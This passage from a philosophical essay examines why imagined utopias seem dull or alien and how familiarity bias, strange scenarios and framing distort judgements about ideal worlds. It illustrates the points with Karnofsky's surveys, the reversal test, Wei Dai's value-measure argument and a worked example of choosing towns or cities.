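- It sounds dull, because it leaves out conflict. People enjoy overcoming difficulties, and they become close by suffering through things together or laughing at someone's expense.
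- It sounds homogeneous, because a writer can describe only a few ways of life, and any one of them will appeal to only a few readers.
- It sounds alien, because we value many things about our own lives that we couldn't list, and so an imagined world always seems to have something missing.

Karnofsky's example is *Walden Two*, B. F. Skinner's novel about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess and tennis. Most of its features sound like improvements on their own, but when Karnofsky pictures living there, he sees fake smiles and people playing tennis half-heartedly while wondering what it is all for.

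He also asked several hundred people online to rate written utopias, some from existing books and some of his own. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The most popular one let people do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else. Its description also said that everyone was wealthy and fulfilled and had strong friendships, so we can't tell from its score how much the freedom contributed.

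Single improvements scored much higher. In a sequel, *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky reports that people gave at least 4.5 to a world where nobody goes hungry, one without violent conflict, and one without racial or sexual discrimination. Similarly, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey of proposals for life after the arrival of human-level AI, observes that people agree more easily about what would be a disaster than about what would be a good life. But the scores may be high partly because each description mentions only one change, so a reader can assume that everything else stays the same, including her friends and her job.

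A brief description gives familiar worlds an unfair advantage. If you compare "people live in small towns" with a page about minds that share memories and have no bodies, you will fill in the towns with market days and gossip from experience, but you will know the minds only from the page. If you prefer the towns, those added details may be part of the reason. Karnofsky suspects that someone from a thousand years ago would have found a description of the present day horrifying, though the world is probably much better now.

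That doesn't make every dull-sounding world a good one. *Walden Two* may sound oppressive because it would be. To check, we can put back whatever we think a description left out. One of Karnofsky's worlds keeps jealousy, failed ambitions and arguments about taste, but guarantees everyone health and comfort. Its artists make "songs" that take fifty years to experience, in which you live through someone's marriage and divorce in a simulation and then walk into a bar where the band is playing exactly the right tune. If you like this world much more than *Walden Two*, you may have objected to *Walden Two*'s lack of trouble or its conformity rather than its comfort.

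### Preferring what we are used to

A preference for familiar things would distort our choices even if we could picture every world perfectly. Suppose a maker wants the people in her galaxy to live for about 80 years, and thinks 800 years would be far too long and eight far too short. She expects to live about 80 years herself, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that were also the best length of life for anyone, anywhere.

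Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the *reversal test* for cases like this. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase a quantity, we ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she must believe that the present amount is about right, and she owes us a reason. A cook who refuses to add or remove salt may have a reason, because he may have tried the soup with more and with less. Our maker, who has never lived for 800 years, can't give that kind of reason.

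Karnofsky offers a more sympathetic explanation of why we resist unfamiliar worlds. Much of modern life would shock someone from three centuries ago, but a person who lived through the changes one at a time might accept them. He thinks it is reasonable to resist a very different world when you haven't gone through the steps leading to it. This is sensible advice for a society, which can turn back if a step goes badly. It is less helpful for judging which world is best, because people can also get used to a bad world one step at a time.

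Familiarity also affects our answers about the experience machine. Shea points out that the world outside Nozick's machine would be almost as strange as the one inside. Anyone in pain could plug in, so nobody would have to suffer. If we also assume that the machines give everyone, including future people, as much pleasure as possible, no scientist or parent outside could make people happier than the machines would. Readers who refuse to plug in may be imagining staying in the world they already know, where their work still helps people.

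If the story begins inside the experience machine, as Carlsmith's does, the machine becomes the familiar option. Suppose someone would refuse to plug in, but would also refuse to leave if she had always lived there. A love of reality can't explain both answers. She might be attached to whatever life she already has, or she might not want to lose the people she knows. We could remove attachment altogether by asking which life she would choose for a stranger who hasn't been born yet.

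### When everything changes at once

An older complaint about philosophers' thought experiments counts against absolute power more than most:

1. We learned to judge what is good in ordinary life, where people age, need food and can't read one another's minds.
2. Judgements that we learned in one setting are reliable only in settings that are similar in the relevant ways.
3. Worlds made with absolute power differ from ordinary life in nearly every way at once.
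4. So our judgements about them are unreliable.

Friendship shows why this is worrying. Part of what we admire in a good friend is that she gives up time she can't get back, stays when she could leave, and keeps secrets that would hurt us if they came out. If minds lived for ever, could be in a thousand places at once, and had nothing to hide, friendship among them might take some other form, or they might have no use for it. If we confidently say that their galaxy is full of wonderful friendships, we are probably imagining people like ourselves with better technology.

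People can also find it hard to keep to the terms of an imagined case. The participants who worried about crowding had already accepted that there would be none, so they were bringing in a fact about ordinary life that the experimenters had tried to remove. A philosopher who imagines a galaxy could easily do the same without noticing.

The best reply is that we need unusual cases because so many things go together in ordinary life. Ross, for example, had to imagine a world of vicious but very lucky people to separate virtue from happiness. Physicists similarly drop a feather and a hammer in a vacuum to separate the effects of gravity from those of the air, even though hardly anything on earth falls in a vacuum.

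The comparison with physics is only partly reassuring, because a physicist can watch the feather fall, whereas we have only our reaction to a description. Still, it suggests comparing worlds that are equally strange and differ in only one respect, so that most of the strangeness is the same in both. We may have no idea how simulated people would spend their days, but we can still ask whether it matters that their physicists' discoveries are true. Comparing a world of hedonium with a world of small towns is much less useful, because almost everything differs.

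Small differences in wording matter too. For one experiment on human extinction, *The Psychology of Existential Risk* adapted a question of Parfit's that compared peace with two nuclear wars. It replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace sounds pleasant in its own right. It also had the lesser disaster kill 80 per cent of people instead of 99, so that participants would find it easier to believe that humanity could recover. Comparing "a peaceful galaxy" with "a competitive galaxy" calls for similar care.

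Wei Dai, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay about unlimited power, raised a problem that better wording can't solve. An agent with a definite measure of value would know what to do with unlimited power, because it would choose whatever scored highest. Humans have no such measure. Evolution gave us dispositions that worked in a limited range of circumstances, and none for handling unlimited power. We could try to find a measure that fits our dispositions, but he thought infinitely many would fit each person equally well.

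To see how this could happen, let *n* be the number of happy people in a world, and consider two measures of its value:

*V*<sub>1</sub> = *n*

*V*<sub>2</sub> = *n* / (1 + *n*/10<sup>20</sup>)

For ten billion people, the two measures differ by only one part in ten billion, so we couldn't tell from any choice anyone has ever faced which one describes her values. But for 10<sup>36</sup> people, *V*<sub>1</sub> gives 10<sup>36</sup>, while *V*<sub>2</sub> gives only about 10<sup>20</sup>. Someone guided by *V*<sub>1</sub> would fill every galaxy she could reach, while someone guided by *V*<sub>2</sub> would get almost all the available value from a small part of one galaxy. We could write down as many such measures as we liked, just as we can draw many curves through the same few dots.

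One answer is to choose the simplest measure, here *V*<sub>1</sub>. That is good practice in physics, but a person's values may not be simple. Another is to ask her which galaxy she prefers and use her reply to decide between the measures. Her reply is some evidence, but it comes from the same dispositions, which she is now using far outside the conditions that formed them. If she hesitates, or replies differently each time, she may have no settled view for the thought experiment to reveal.

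Dai's argument weakens a judgement least when all the measures that remotely fit our dispositions agree on it. For example, they all rank a galaxy of happy towns above one of torture chambers. The argument most weakens claims about exactly how quickly the value of extra people declines, because almost nothing in ordinary life depends on that rate.

### Four checks on one choice

These findings suggest some safeguards. Suppose Nadia, who likes small towns, can fill her galaxy in one of two ways. In the first, 10<sup>30</sup> people, each with a welfare of 90, live in towns of 3,000. In the second, a thousand times as many people, each with a welfare of 60, live in enormous cities. She chooses the towns.

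First, she can reverse the starting point. She imagines that a machine is about to build the cities unless she stops it, and then that it is about to build the towns. She wants the towns both times, so she isn't just accepting whatever would happen anyway. Next she asks whether towns of 300 or 30,000 would be worse than towns of 3,000. Both seem worse to her, but the only reason she can find is that she grew up in a town of 3,000. She decides to stop caring about the exact size.

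She can then shrink the numbers while keeping the ratio the same, and choose between creating one town of 3,000 people at 90 and one city of three million at 60. To her surprise, she prefers the city, because three million good lives seem too many to give up for one very happy town. She may have chosen the towns originally because 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>33</sup> both felt like "a huge number of people". But the smaller case doesn't automatically overrule the larger one. If she thinks the first city would be a great good and the trillionth would add almost nothing, she can consistently prefer one city to one town and a galaxy of towns to a galaxy of cities.

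Nadia had been picturing the towns from a hillside at dusk, with lights in all the windows, and the cities as a grey mass seen from an aeroplane. So she picks one inhabitant of each by lot and describes an ordinary Tuesday in that person's life. In the town she gets a baker's apprentice who has to sell bread every morning to a man she loves and who doesn't love her. In the city she gets a retired tram driver who sings in a choir and knows forty of his neighbours. The apprentice is still the happier of the two, since Nadia has fixed their welfare, but the city now seems to her to be full of particular people. One vivid person can mislead her as badly as a distant view, so she draws a few more from each place and makes sure to include some of the unhappiest.

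Finally, she changes who holds the power. People often judge an outcome differently when they would have to cause it. In a pilot study by Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman, which Caviola and colleagues describe, all 14 participants refused to press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and ten others a minute of equally intense pleasure. Most said they would refuse however many others received the pleasure. They may have thought the pain outweighed any amount of pleasure, or been unwilling to inflict the pain themselves.

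So Nadia supposes that chance will choose the galaxy and that she will never find out the result. Now she hopes for the cities. When she asks why she would still build the towns herself, she realises that she is afraid of being responsible for so many people. That fear is a reason to be careful with power, but not to think that the towns are better.
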